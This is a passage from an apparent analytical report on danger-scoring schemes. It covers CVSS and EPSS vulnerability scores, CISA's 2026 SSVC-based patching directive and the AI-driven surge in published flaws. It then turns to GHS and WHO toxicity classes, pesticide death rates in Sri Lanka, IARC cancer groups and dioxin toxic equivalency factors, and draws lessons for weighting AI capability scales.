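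| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | EPSS | 16 of 40 | 40.0% | 0.83% |
| January to March 2026 | CVSS | 4 of 11 | 36.4% | 0.53% |
| January to March 2026 | EPSS | 3 of 11 | 27.3% | 0.40% |

Choosing 5% at random would catch about two of the 40 flaws from 2025. CVSS did somewhat better, and EPSS did much better. The later period has only 11 listed flaws, which is too few to show which system is better.

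The CVSS results also depend on how ties are broken, because so many flaws share a score. In the 2025 list, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws tied at 9.8, and the researchers chose among the tied flaws by publication date. With other choices, CVSS could have caught anywhere from three to nine exploited flaws, still fewer than EPSS caught. For early 2026 the range was one to five, so either system could have come out ahead. Because of this range compression, CVSS gives almost no help to a security team that can handle only 5% of all flaws and must choose which ones.

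The test leaves out the fastest attacks. Of the 132 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed, 92 were already on the list by the thirtieth day, so there was nothing left to predict. More than half of the remaining 40 were missed by both systems. The test used version 4 of EPSS because FIRST began publishing version 5 on 15 June 2026, after the last scores in the test.

A week after publication, one vulnerability in the test had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. By the thirtieth day, its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%, but its CVSS score had dropped to 8.8 because the national database's own rating had replaced one from another source. CISA listed the vulnerability in March 2026.

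Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat told CyberScoop that EPSS is very good on Microsoft and Adobe products but has little visibility of routers and open-source software. EPSS also doesn't estimate how much harm an attack would do. It depends on a long record of attacks on thousands of flaws. Nobody has a comparable record of harm done with AI models, so evaluators could not yet train a similar model to predict which AI skills people will misuse.

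### Decision trees and the federal deadlines of 2026

Spring and colleagues, who criticized the CVSS formula, developed an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). It is a decision tree in which the user's answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action, such as patching at once or waiting for the next routine update. SSVC involves no arithmetic, so the objection to adding and multiplying ordinal ratings doesn't apply to it.

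On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive to US civilian agencies that is based on SSVC. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets deadlines by four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

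Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), an explanation by a company that sells security software, the directive sorts them into five groups:

| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | Listed flaws that give total control |
| Three days | Some unlisted flaws, such as those on exposed systems that attackers can automate for total control |
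| 14 days | Most other listed flaws and several dangerous unlisted combinations |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as flaws on internal systems that attackers can automate for partial control |
| Next system upgrade | Flaws that meet none of the four criteria |

An agency may get a later deadline if it disconnects a system from the internet, and it gets an earlier one if CISA adds the flaw to its list. The tree also takes account of automation, which doesn't affect a CVSS score.

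CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that when CISA tried the rules on the flaws at one large agency, 1% needed a fix within three days and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This shows how much work the rules save, but not how many attacks they would have prevented. People still had to judge which combinations deserve a three-day deadline and which deserve a 14-day one.

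The directive may also be hard to follow. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA says it publishes the answers to the last three questions for every flaw. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company that sells such answers, puts the coverage at 45.8% in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*.

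### The defence that CVSS measures severity

Defenders of CVSS say outcome tests like these judge it by the wrong standard. FIRST has always said that the base score measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. A flaw can be severe even if no attacker ever exploits it. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco told CyberScoop that most complaints come from people who treat CVSS as a complete solution, and that he has never seen a successful security programme that ignores the base score.

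This is a fair description of how FIRST designed CVSS, but many people use it differently. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of participants used it to decide which flaws to fix first and 56% used it in risk assessments. Only 55% used the optional threat or environmental ratings at work. That is still more than Rapid7's account would suggest, though people who volunteer for a survey about CVSS may be unusually careful with it. Allodi and Massacci also quote US government guidance that told organisations to use base scores to help decide which flaws to fix first.

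The defence also leaves the severity claim untested. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. Records of attacks can show whether CVSS predicts attempts, which FIRST never promised. Testing severity would require comparing the scores of attacked flaws with the damage that each attack did. Neither Allodi and Massacci nor Martinuz and Ceravolo measured damage, so their results don't show whether a successful attack on a flaw scored 9.8 does more harm than one on a flaw scored 7.5, or how much more.

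### Rules tied to scores

The payment card industry's cut-off of 4.0 shows that a score may do little to separate flaws once a rule depends on it. In Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws from across the software industry, 95% of the scored flaws published in November 2026 rated Medium or higher. Medium starts at 4.0, so a merchant who has to fix everything at or above the cut-off has to fix nearly everything a scan finds.

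US federal rules have moved away from CVSS in stages. A 2019 directive gave agencies 15 days to fix Critical flaws on systems open to the internet and 30 days to fix High ones. A 2021 directive set deadlines for every flaw on CISA's list, usually two weeks, whatever its score. The 2026 directive replaced both and, according to the patching company Automox, dropped CVSS as a required input. Agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for its suppliers. Urgent orders were already routine by then. Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agencies got only days to fix flaws in PHP that hackers were already using.

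Private rules can be cruder, and Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes some of them in *CVSS is dead to us* (2025). Curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with more than twenty billion installations. Companies run scanners that raise an alert whenever they find a version of curl with a flaw above a certain score. Some customers are required by contract to deal with these alerts within a fixed number of days, and some users have deleted parts of their operating system to stop an alert.

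Stenberg and the other curl developers refuse to issue CVSS scores. They argue that a single score can't fit a library that people use in many different ways, so they use their knowledge of the code to rate each flaw as low, medium, high or critical. The Linux kernel developers don't rate severity at all. But other organisations may add a score to any flaw that lacks one, and in late 2024 CISA gave 9.1, a Critical score, to a curl flaw that the project had rated low. Stenberg asked CISA to lower it to 5.3 or less. CISA changed it to 3.4 within ninety minutes, without giving a reason.

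Some readers replied that Stenberg's complaint was about CISA's raters, not CVSS. Allor makes a similar point about the national database. It had 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year, or roughly 7 to 15 per analyst every working day. The analysts assumed the worst whenever they lacked information, and auditors then treated their scores as fixed. Stenberg answers that better raters wouldn't help, because no single score can suit every installation.

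### Shifted scores and suspected motives

In the curl case, a score changed after a complaint, and the change was probably a correction. Wunder and colleagues found something closer to manipulation. Their study included two minor weaknesses that can't lead to a successful attack by themselves. One participant wrote that the result had been "forced" to be Low "by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector". Another was reluctant to rate confidentiality as unharmed because the score would then be 0. Both worked backwards from the score they thought was right, though neither had anything to gain from it.

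There is much less evidence that people shift scores for profit. When Stenberg wrote in January 2025, curl paid people more for reporting flaws that the project rated as more severe, but he doesn't describe anyone exaggerating for money. SecurityBrief UK covers a report which argues that researchers gain prestige from publishing flaws, and that some of the organisations that register flaws avoid rejecting doubtful ones. Its examples include a score of 9.1 for a flaw in a system that was no longer in use. Such scores are hard to defend, but overworked or cautious raters could also have produced them. It is also plausible that software companies play down their own flaws to gain time or avoid embarrassment, but none of these sources documents a case.

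### The surge of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. The number of published flaws then rose steeply. Epoch AI's monthly counts give these figures:

| Month | High and Critical flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 1,634 | 3,983 |
| February 2026 | 1,905 | 4,417 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 6,824 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 12,252 |
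| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

FIRST had raised its forecast for the year to roughly 66,000 flaws, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026). The actual total passed that in September and reached about 109,000 by 5 December.

Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 High and Critical flaws from 21 large organisations in July, five times the record from before the Mythos announcement. AI systems almost certainly caused much of this increase, though not all of it, and Epoch AI says people may also have been looking harder. Poleg, in *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*, notes that the rise had begun by February. Anthropic had been using Mythos to find flaws before announcing it, which may explain part of the early increase.

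The mix of scores changed less than the volume. High and Critical flaws made up 44% of scored flaws in 2025 and 51% in November 2026, while the Critical share stayed at about 9%. Because of the higher volume, a rule such as "patch everything above 7.0" now creates about five times as much work as it did a year earlier. Known attacks have grown far more slowly. The security company Trend Micro counted 245 additions to CISA's list in 2025 and projected about 300 for 2026. However, it made that projection before the busiest months, and the list may lag behind attackers who also use AI. If known attacks really are growing more slowly than scored flaws, a High score is now an even weaker predictor of attack.

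The surge has also changed who does the scoring. The National Vulnerability Database had had a backlog since early 2024, even though its staff analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. NIST (2026), which runs the database, announced in April that it would analyse only flaws that meet its priority criteria. It also stopped routinely adding its own score to flaws submitted with one. Those scores often come from the company that made the flawed product, which has an interest in the result, and in many of these cases users no longer get a second score from NIST.

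Most of the CVSS scores in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test came from outside NIST. When the researchers ignored those scores, CVSS caught only one of the 40 listed flaws from 2025 and none of the 11 from early 2026.

New rules still set deadlines by severity band. When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it has normally given the developers 90 days before making the flaw public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for High and Critical flaws and 45 days for all others, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. Developers who can argue that a flaw is only Medium will therefore get 15 more days to fix it.

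## Toxicity classes and how they compare with human poisonings

Toxicologists divide chemicals into bands by LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Because the LD50 is a measured quantity, their arithmetic is easier to justify than that of CVSS raters. But the LD50 is based on deaths among rats, and for some chemicals it has poorly predicted deaths among people.

### How laboratories measure an LD50

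Laboratories report the LD50 in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg). *Test Guideline No. 425 Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a standard way to estimate it with few animals. A technician gives one rat, usually a female, a single dose through a stomach tube and watches it for 48 hours. For the next rat, the technician multiplies the dose by 3.2 if the first rat survived or divides it by 3.2 if it died. The first dose is 175 mg/kg when nobody knows how toxic the substance is.

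Testing stops once the outcome has switched between survival and death often enough, for instance five times within six animals. The technician watches the survivors for 14 days in total, and a program then finds the LD50 that best fits the pattern of deaths. If three rats survive 175 mg/kg and three die at 550 mg/kg, in alternation, the estimate is about 310 mg/kg, midway between the two doses on a logarithmic scale.

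An LD50 is one point on a dose-response curve, so two poisons with the same LD50 can differ in how many animals they kill at lower doses. A tenth of the LD50 would kill about 2% of animals if the curve has the steepness that the OECD method assumes by default, and practically none if it has the steepest slope in the guideline.

### The GHS categories and the WHO classes

The tenth edition of the GHS, from the United Nations (2023), divides oral LD50s into five categories. An eleventh edition followed in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025). The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies pesticides under a separate scheme, which has used the GHS limits as its starting point since 2009. The last column of this table gives the WHO (2020) classes.

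| GHS category | Oral LD50 in mg/kg | Warning on the label | WHO pesticide class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Skull and crossbones, "Fatal if swallowed" | Ia, extremely hazardous |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones, "Fatal if swallowed" | Ib, highly hazardous |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones, "Toxic if swallowed" | II, moderately hazardous |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark, "Harmful if swallowed" | II, moderately hazardous |
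| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | No symbol, "May be harmful if swallowed" | III, slightly hazardous |

WHO adds a class U for pesticides with an LD50 of 5,000 mg/kg or more, which are unlikely to do acute harm in normal use.

The GHS bands are roughly logarithmic. The upper limit of Category 2 is 10 times its lower limit, and for Categories 3 and 4 the factor is between 6 and 7. Logarithmic bands suit LD50s because the values vary so widely that equal steps of 2,000 mg/kg would put every serious poison in the same band. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) collected LD50s from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a 500,000-fold range, in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*.

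The scale still compresses differences among the most toxic chemicals, because Category 1 has no lower LD50 limit. A chemical with an LD50 of 0.02 mg/kg is 250 times as toxic as one with an LD50 of 5 mg/kg, but both are in Category 1. In Category 5, which covers the mildest poisons, LD50s differ by a factor of at most 2.5. An AI danger scale with an open-ended top band would likewise compress differences among the items that matter most.

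The middle WHO class, class II, now groups together pesticides with a wider range of toxicity. Before 2009, it covered solid pesticides with an LD50 of 50 to 500 mg/kg, a tenfold range. It now covers 50 to 2,000 mg/kg, a fortyfold range. The weedkiller propanil, with an LD50 of about 1,400 mg/kg, moved from class III to class II only because the limits changed.

### Mixtures and dilution

People rarely handle pure chemicals, so the GHS has a formula for mixtures. It uses each ingredient's acute toxicity estimate (ATE), which is normally its LD50:

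100 / ATE_mix = Σ Cᵢ / ATEᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture. The ATE is a lethal dose, so dividing by it gives a measure of potency. The formula adds up the ingredients' potencies, weighted by their amounts. Harmless ingredients such as water and sugar contribute nothing.

A pure substance with an ATE of 100 mg/kg belongs in Category 3. If it makes up 10% of a mixture with a harmless carrier, the right-hand side is 10/100 = 0.1, so the mixture has an ATE of 1,000 mg/kg and falls into Category 4. At 4%, the right-hand side is 0.04 and the ATE is 2,500 mg/kg, which is Category 5.

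Dilution reduces the amount of poison in each gram of the product, but it doesn't change the toxicity of the substance or the total amount of poison. A kilogram of the pure substance and 25 kilograms of the 4% mixture contain the same amount of it. The average score on an AI test has a similar weakness. If an evaluator adds 900 harmless tasks to 100 dangerous ones and the model fails all the new tasks, its average falls by nine-tenths, but it can still do every dangerous task it could do before.

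A strong poison can make up most of the sum even in small amounts. If a mixture contains 10% of a substance with an ATE of 100 mg/kg and 20% of one with an ATE of 1,000 mg/kg, the sum is 10/100 + 20/1,000 = 0.12. The ATE of the mixture is 100/0.12, or about 833 mg/kg, and the first substance accounts for five-sixths of the toxicity.

The United Nations also has a rule for untested ingredients. If they make up more than 10% of the mixture, the rule subtracts their percentage from the 100 in the formula. Suppose half of a mixture is untested, and the other half consists of 10% of the same poison and 40% harmless carrier. The left-hand side becomes 50 / ATE_mix, and the result is 500 mg/kg instead of 1,000. In effect, the rule treats the untested half as if it were as toxic as the tested half. This falls between ignoring untested ingredients and assuming the worst about them, which is how the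 CVSS version 4.0 calculator handles blank optional ratings.

Sometimes a company knows an ingredient's category but not its LD50. The GHS supplies a value to put into the formula, and these values imply a set of weights:

| Category of the ingredient | Value used as ATE, in mg/kg | Potency relative to Category 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 500 |
| 3 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 500 | 5 |
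| 5 | 2,500 | 1 |

A gram of a Category 1 chemical therefore counts as much as five kilograms of a Category 5 one. Chen and colleagues' weights of 4, 2 and 1 for software flaws span a much narrower range. The United Nations chose values towards the toxic end of each category, so that a company that knows only the category will usually overstate the danger. These values have a stated connection to something a laboratory can measure, unlike the constants in CVSS.

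If a company has tested a mixture and then dilutes it with something no more toxic than the least toxic original ingredient, the rules still let it choose between keeping the original category and calculating a new one with the formula. A company that wanted a milder label would have reason to use the formula.

### How often repeat tests agree

Karmaus and colleagues gathered 7,574 results from rat studies for 2,441 chemicals, each with at least two results. They found that, on average, a further study would put a chemical in the same toxicity category as the previous study about 60% of the time.

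| Category in one study | Same category in another study | Most common other result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | Category 2, 34.9% |
| 2 | 48.9% | Category 3, 33.2% |
| 3 | 61.9% | Category 4, 28.9% |
| 4 | 66.1% | Category 5, 21.8% |
| 5 | 75.0% | Category 4, 23.8% |

Results agree most often in Category 5, partly because the researchers put every LD50 above 2,000 mg/kg there, so no result could fall into a milder category. Most disagreements are between neighbouring categories, but some are much larger. One study of iridium tetrachloride found an LD50 of 4.67 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 1, and another found 1,560 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 4.

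These figures may exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. When several databases listed the same value for a chemical, the researchers usually kept only one copy, because they couldn't tell whether the entries came from separate studies. That would have removed some matching results from separate studies.

The researchers found no pattern in the chemicals' structures, physical properties or uses that explained the variation. They suspect it comes from differences between animals and between laboratories. The LD50 can also vary greatly between strains of rat. For the dioxin TCDD, it is below 18 micrograms per kilogram in one strain and more than 400 times higher, above 7,200, in another.

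Agreement of 60% is no better than the 62% Holm and Afridi found between CVSS ratings and the national database's severity bands. But because LD50 is measured on a ratio scale, toxicologists can say how large the usual error is. Karmaus and colleagues put the margin at a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, so a measured LD50 of 5 mg/kg could mean anything from 2.9 to 8.7 mg/kg. A Category 3 chemical is clear of both category borders by this margin only if its measured LD50 is between about 87 and 173 mg/kg. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from dividing a continuous quantity into bands, and people who can use the LD50 itself avoid that part of the problem.

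Categories based on other animal tests can be less reliable still. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, a review of published repeat tests, includes a study of eye irritation in rabbits in which agreement between repeat tests was 73% for serious eye damage and 94% for chemicals that need no classification, but only 16% for the mildest class of irritant.

### Different classes for the same chemical

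The GHS is less uniform than its name suggests, because each government decides which parts to adopt. The European Union's rules stop at Category 4, as REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic* shows. The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has its own categories with limits at 50, 500 and 5,000 mg/kg. The same LD50 can therefore lead to quite different results:

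| Oral LD50 | United Nations GHS | European Union | EPA | WHO, if a pesticide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg/kg | Category 2 | Category 2 | Category I | Class Ib |
| 400 mg/kg | Category 4 | Category 4 | Category II | Class II |
| 3,000 mg/kg | Category 5 | Not classified | Category III | Class III |

Authorities with the same limits can also disagree if they rely on different studies. WHO normally takes the lowest LD50 it considers reliable, while the United Nations asks for scientific judgement in choosing the most appropriate one. Two studies of pindone, a rat poison, gave LD50s of 10.3 and 280 mg/kg. The lower figure would put pindone in Category 2, and the higher would put it in Category 3.

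The European Union, Japan, New Zealand and Australia all publish official GHS classifications, according to *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations*. The European Chemicals Agency also publishes how many company notifications it has received for each category of a chemical, which shows where companies disagree. It is less clear how often the official lists conflict, but they could differ on many chemicals. In Karmaus and colleagues' data, 969 of the 2,441 chemicals (roughly 40%) had results in more than one GHS category, so two authorities could each follow the rules and still put the same chemical in different categories.

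### Death rates among poisoned patients

*Acute Human Lethal Toxicity of Agricultural Pesticides* (Dawson, Eddleston and colleagues, 2010) is an unusually direct test of toxicity classes against human outcomes. It followed 9,302 patients in Sri Lanka who had deliberately swallowed a single pesticide and reached one of two rural hospitals between 2002 and 2008. Doctors identified the pesticide in 7,461 cases, usually from what the patient or relatives told them. Blood tests on 808 of these patients confirmed the account about 95% of the time. Overall, 10.1% of the patients died.

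Adding up the counts for individual pesticides gives a death rate for each WHO class, as defined by the limits in force at the time. The last column covers only pesticides with at least 100 patients.

| WHO class | Patients | Deaths | Death rate | Range between pesticides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ib, highly hazardous | 519 | 10 | 1.9% | 1.0% (one pesticide) |
| II, moderately hazardous | 4,192 | 648 | 15.5% | 5.8% to 42.7% |
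| III, slightly hazardous | 1,323 | 83 | 6.3% | 1.9% to 10.9% |
| Below III | 1,260 | 29 | 2.3% | 0.8% to 2.9% |

From class II downwards, the death rates fall in the expected order. Class Ib should be the deadliest but has the lowest rate, mostly because of one product. Of its 519 patients, 479 had swallowed carbofuran, an insecticide that stayed on sale in Sri Lanka as weak granules although the country had banned class I pesticides from farming.

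Carbofuran also shows how far the mixture formula can correct a class. Its LD50 is 8 mg/kg, compared with 250 mg/kg for the related insecticide carbosulfan, which makes it appear 31 times as toxic. Carbofuran was sold as 3% granules and carbosulfan as a 25% liquid, so the formula gives the products LD50s of about 267 and 1,000 mg/kg, a difference of less than four times. Yet carbosulfan killed 10.7% of patients and carbofuran only 1.0%. Dawson and colleagues attribute this reversal to the products' formulations. Carbofuran still looks more toxic after the adjustment for concentration, which suggests that concentration was not the only factor.

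The rat LD50 put most of the 16 pesticides with at least 100 patients in roughly the right order of human death rate, but it gave little idea of how much deadlier one was than another. The rank correlation between toxicity to rats and the human death rate is about 0.55, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. Without carbofuran it rises to about 0.83. A commentary, *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality*, called the human results "sharply discordant" with the WHO classes, which is too harsh for the LD50 itself.

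### Why the rat dose missed paraquat

The weedkiller paraquat is the clearest case. Its LD50 of 150 mg/kg is close to the 135 mg/kg of the insecticide chlorpyrifos, and both are in class II. But 42.7% of the patients who had swallowed paraquat died (243 of 569), compared with 7.6% for chlorpyrifos. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex widened the gap.

Medical treatment probably explains much of why two poisons that are equally deadly to rats can have very different death rates in people. Laboratory rats aren't treated, but patients are. Doctors have antidotes for insecticides like chlorpyrifos, but no treatment has proved effective against paraquat.

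Dawson and colleagues note that rats are also better than people at detoxifying organophosphates, the family that includes chlorpyrifos. That would make chlorpyrifos look safer in rats than it is in people, so this difference can't explain why paraquat was so much deadlier. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, points out that the effects of paraquat can be delayed. A short test could miss late deaths, and OECD warns that its method is impractical if death is likely to take five days or more. But the usual 14 days of observation should catch many late deaths.

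Human death rates also depend on the solvent, the concentration and how much people swallow. Buckley, Fahim and colleagues (2021) say in *Case fatality of agricultural pesticides after self-poisoning in Sri Lanka* that nobody fully understands why the animal and human results differ.

Diluting paraquat puts it in an even milder class. A 20% solution, once common in Sri Lanka, has a calculated LD50 of 750 mg/kg and falls in GHS Category 4, "Harmful if swallowed". A 6.5% solution, the later legal maximum there, has a calculated LD50 of about 2,300 mg/kg and falls in Category 5. Buckley and colleagues found that the death rate fell from 50% to 23% before the complete ban, probably because of this dilution and an earlier change meant to reduce absorption. The rate was still far higher than for other weedkillers.

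The official rules would allow a stricter class for paraquat. The United Nations tells classifiers to consider human data where they exist, and WHO lets them raise a pesticide's class if it causes irreversible damage to vital organs or if its hazard to people differs from what the LD50 suggests. The 2019 edition of WHO's classification lists Dawson and colleagues' paper in its references. But paraquat was still in class II when Buckley and colleagues wrote in 2021.

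One defence of the WHO scheme is that it was not meant to cover deliberate poisoning, since WHO defines hazard as the acute risk that someone might meet by accident while handling the product as instructed. But governments use the classes to decide which pesticides to allow, so this defence has the same weakness as the defence that CVSS measures severity and not risk. Dawson and colleagues add that the amounts swallowed by accident and on purpose overlap, so the hospital data are relevant to accidents too.

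### Bans based on human deaths

Paraquat and two insecticides, dimethoate and fenthion, accounted for 17.6% of the patients in the 2010 study but 47% of the deaths. All three were in class II, so a rule against class I pesticides would have left them on the market. Sri Lanka decided in 2008 to withdraw the three pesticides, using the hospital data, and completed the bans by 2011.

Dawson and colleagues had estimated the effect beforehand. In a group the size of the one they studied, the 769 deaths would fall to between 351 and 516, depending on which pesticides people took instead. A list of weights doesn't account for this kind of substitution, because it rates each item as though the others would stay the same.

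Buckley and colleagues later extended the study to nine hospitals and 34,902 patients. The overall death rate fell from 10.5% in 2002–2006 to 3.7% in 2013–2019. Better medical care helped, since the rate also fell modestly for pesticides that stayed on sale. To separate the effect of the bans from that of better care, the researchers compared years in which the three banned pesticides made up different shares of all poisonings. Each percentage point increase in their share multiplied the odds of death by 1.055. Their share fell by about 16 points, and 1.055¹⁶ is about 2.4, so the bans alone would have cut the odds by more than half. This estimate comes from records, not an experiment, but Sri Lanka's suicides also fell by 70% over two decades, and researchers found no measurable loss of farm output.

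The rat-based classes had also been useful. Sri Lanka had withdrawn class I pesticides by 1995 and the insecticide endosulfan in 1998, and the number of suicides halved over the same period. The LD50 seems to have identified many of the worst products, and hospital records then revealed the ones it had missed.

Both research teams want human death rates built into the classes. Dawson and colleagues suggested that a pesticide should leave class II if it kills more than 10% or 15% of patients who receive basic treatment. Buckley and colleagues propose a limit of 5%, and eventually 2%. Such a limit is based on the outcome regulators want to prevent, but it requires data on many patients from comparable hospitals. *Pesticide-specific case fatality and clinical outcomes among poisoning cases in Tanzania* reports that 56 of 60 paraquat patients died. The weedkiller glyphosate would exceed the 5%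 limit in the same records, where 45.5% of patients died, though there were only 11 cases. It would meet the limit in Sri Lanka, where 2.4% of nearly 4,000 patients died.

AI evaluators have no such records yet, but the Sri Lankan case suggests designing a scale that can incorporate them later and stating in advance what would move an item to a higher band. WHO allowed for human evidence but set no figure that would require a change of class.

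### Cancer groups and the strength of evidence

The acute toxicity categories grade how small a dose kills. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, instead grades the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer. Group 1 covers things that are carcinogenic to humans, Group 2A those that probably are, Group 2B those that possibly are, and Group 3 those that IARC can't classify on the available evidence. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures* places this grading in the first step of a risk assessment, when scientists identify a hazard before estimating how much of it people encounter.

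The groups reflect the strength of the evidence, not potency. Tobacco smoke, plutonium and processed meat are all in Group 1 because the evidence is strong for each of them. A reader who takes the groups for a danger scale could conclude that processed meat is as dangerous as smoking.

Boobis and colleagues (2016), a group of toxicologists, criticized this approach in a paper whose title calls such schemes outmoded. They objected that it puts processed meat in the same category as mustard gas. They argued that sorting substances by hazard alone causes health scares and unnecessary costs and can drive useful products off the market. In their view, classifiers should also consider potency and exposure.

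IARC replies to such criticism that its groups describe the strength of the evidence and that other bodies estimate risk. When it classified processed meat in 2015, it said this did not mean that processed meat was as dangerous as tobacco. It cited estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year from diets high in processed meat, compared with about a million from smoking.

The reply correctly explains what the groups mean. Scientists have to establish that a substance causes cancer before they can work out how much cancer it causes. But a grade of evidence is a poor way to weight danger. Suppose scientists are 99% sure that one chemical gives cancer to 1 in 100,000 of the people exposed to it, and 30% sure that another gives cancer to 1 in 100. The expected harm from the second is about 300 times as great, although the first would get the higher grade. An AI scale would have the same flaw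 if it gave the most weight to the skills that evaluators were most certain a model had.

Rules attached to the label make the dispute sharper. *Scientific Issues Relevant to Setting Regulatory Criteria to Identify Endocrine-Disrupting Substances* explains that the European Union also sorts carcinogens by strength of evidence, not potency. According to *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity*, calling a chemical a carcinogen automatically makes it a "substance of very high concern", which brings mandatory controls and can lead to a ban. *The codification of hazard and its impact* argues that people fight hardest over a classification when it has only two possible results and one of them triggers a ban. Each side then collects evidence for the answer it wants. A ban can also backfire if manufacturers switch to a less-studied substitute that turns out to be worse.

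## Adding up danger with toxicity weights

Toxicity classes help regulators sort chemicals but not add up the danger from several at once. For that, regulators multiply the amount of each chemical by a weight and sum the results. The GHS formula for mixtures does this with weights based on lethal doses. Two larger schemes work the same way, one for 29 closely related pollutants and the other for more than 400 industrial chemicals that have little in common. Their totals have the same form as D, the weighted total over AI tasks, with amounts in place of success rates.

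### One dioxin as the yardstick

Dioxins form when waste burns. Some polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which industry once used as coolants and lubricants, act on the body in a similar way. People take in a mixture of these compounds with fatty food, so a separate limit for each would miss their combined effect. Toxicologists therefore give the most toxic dioxin, TCDD, a toxic equivalency factor (TEF) of 1 and rate the others against it. A compound with a TEF of 0.1 counts as one-tenth as toxic as TCDD. The total is the toxic equivalent (TEQ):

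TEQ = Σ Cᵢ × TEFᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the concentration of compound i. EPA illustrates the sum with a sample that contains three compounds, using the factors from 2005:

| Compound | Concentration, parts per trillion | TEF | Contribution | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCDD | 10 | 1 | 10 | 47.6% |
| 2,3,4,7,8-PeCDF, a close relative of the dioxins | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 42.9% |
| PCB 126 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 9.5% |
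| Total | 60 | | 21 | |

The sample therefore counts as equivalent to one with 21 parts per trillion of TCDD alone. TCDD is only a sixth of the three compounds by amount but almost half of the weighted total.

The factors come from experiments that compare a compound with TCDD. Researchers find the dose of each that produces half the maximum effect, then divide the TCDD dose by the other compound's dose. If reaching that effect takes 2 micrograms of TCDD and 20 of the other compound, the relative potency is 0.1. Van den Berg, Birnbaum and colleagues (2006), in *The 2005 World Health Organization Reevaluation of Human and Mammalian Toxic Equivalency*, recommend testing both compounds on animals of the same strain, sex and age in the same laboratory. Strains of rat, for instance, differ widely in their sensitivity to TCDD.

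### What the sum assumes

The method depends on a shared mechanism. All 29 compounds bind to the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, a protein that controls the activity of many genes. Toxicologists give a compound a factor only if it resembles the dioxins in structure, binds to this receptor, causes harm through it, and builds up in the food chain. The sum excludes harm that arises in other ways. *Mixture Effects of Metals, PCBs, Dioxins, and Furans on Liver Function*, a 2026 study, combines the dioxin-like compounds in people's blood into one total but analyses metals and other PCBs separately because those substances have no factors.

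Using a single factor also requires parallel dose-response curves, meaning that the ratio of two compounds' potencies is the same at every dose. If a compound were a tenth as potent as TCDD at high doses but a hundredth as potent at low ones, no single factor would be right. Van den Berg and colleagues concede that experiments often don't produce parallel curves.

Finally, the compounds must neither strengthen nor weaken each other's effects. Researchers can test this by giving animals a mixture and comparing the effect with the prediction. For a mixture of nine compounds given to rats, the effect was within a factor of two of the prediction. In another rat study, the prediction was about twice the measured effect. Van den Berg and colleagues call this accuracy "somewhat surprising", since each factor was uncertain by about an order of magnitude. But they cite evidence that chemicals outside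 the group can act on the same receptor and change how toxic TCDD is, and the sum doesn't account for those interactions.

### How experts set and revised the factors

In June 2005 WHO brought a panel of experts to Geneva to review the factors. The panel started from 634 measurements of relative potency in 83 publications. The measurements varied so much in quality that the panel relied on its judgment instead of an average. It put every factor on a scale with steps of half an order of magnitude (0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and so on), and assumed that each could be wrong by at least one step in either direction. It also favored the higher measurements, to protect health.

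With these error ranges, the factor of 0.3 in the three-compound sample could be anything from 0.1 to 1, and the factor of 0.1 anything from 0.03 to 0.3. The total of 21 could therefore be as low as 13.6 or as high as 46.

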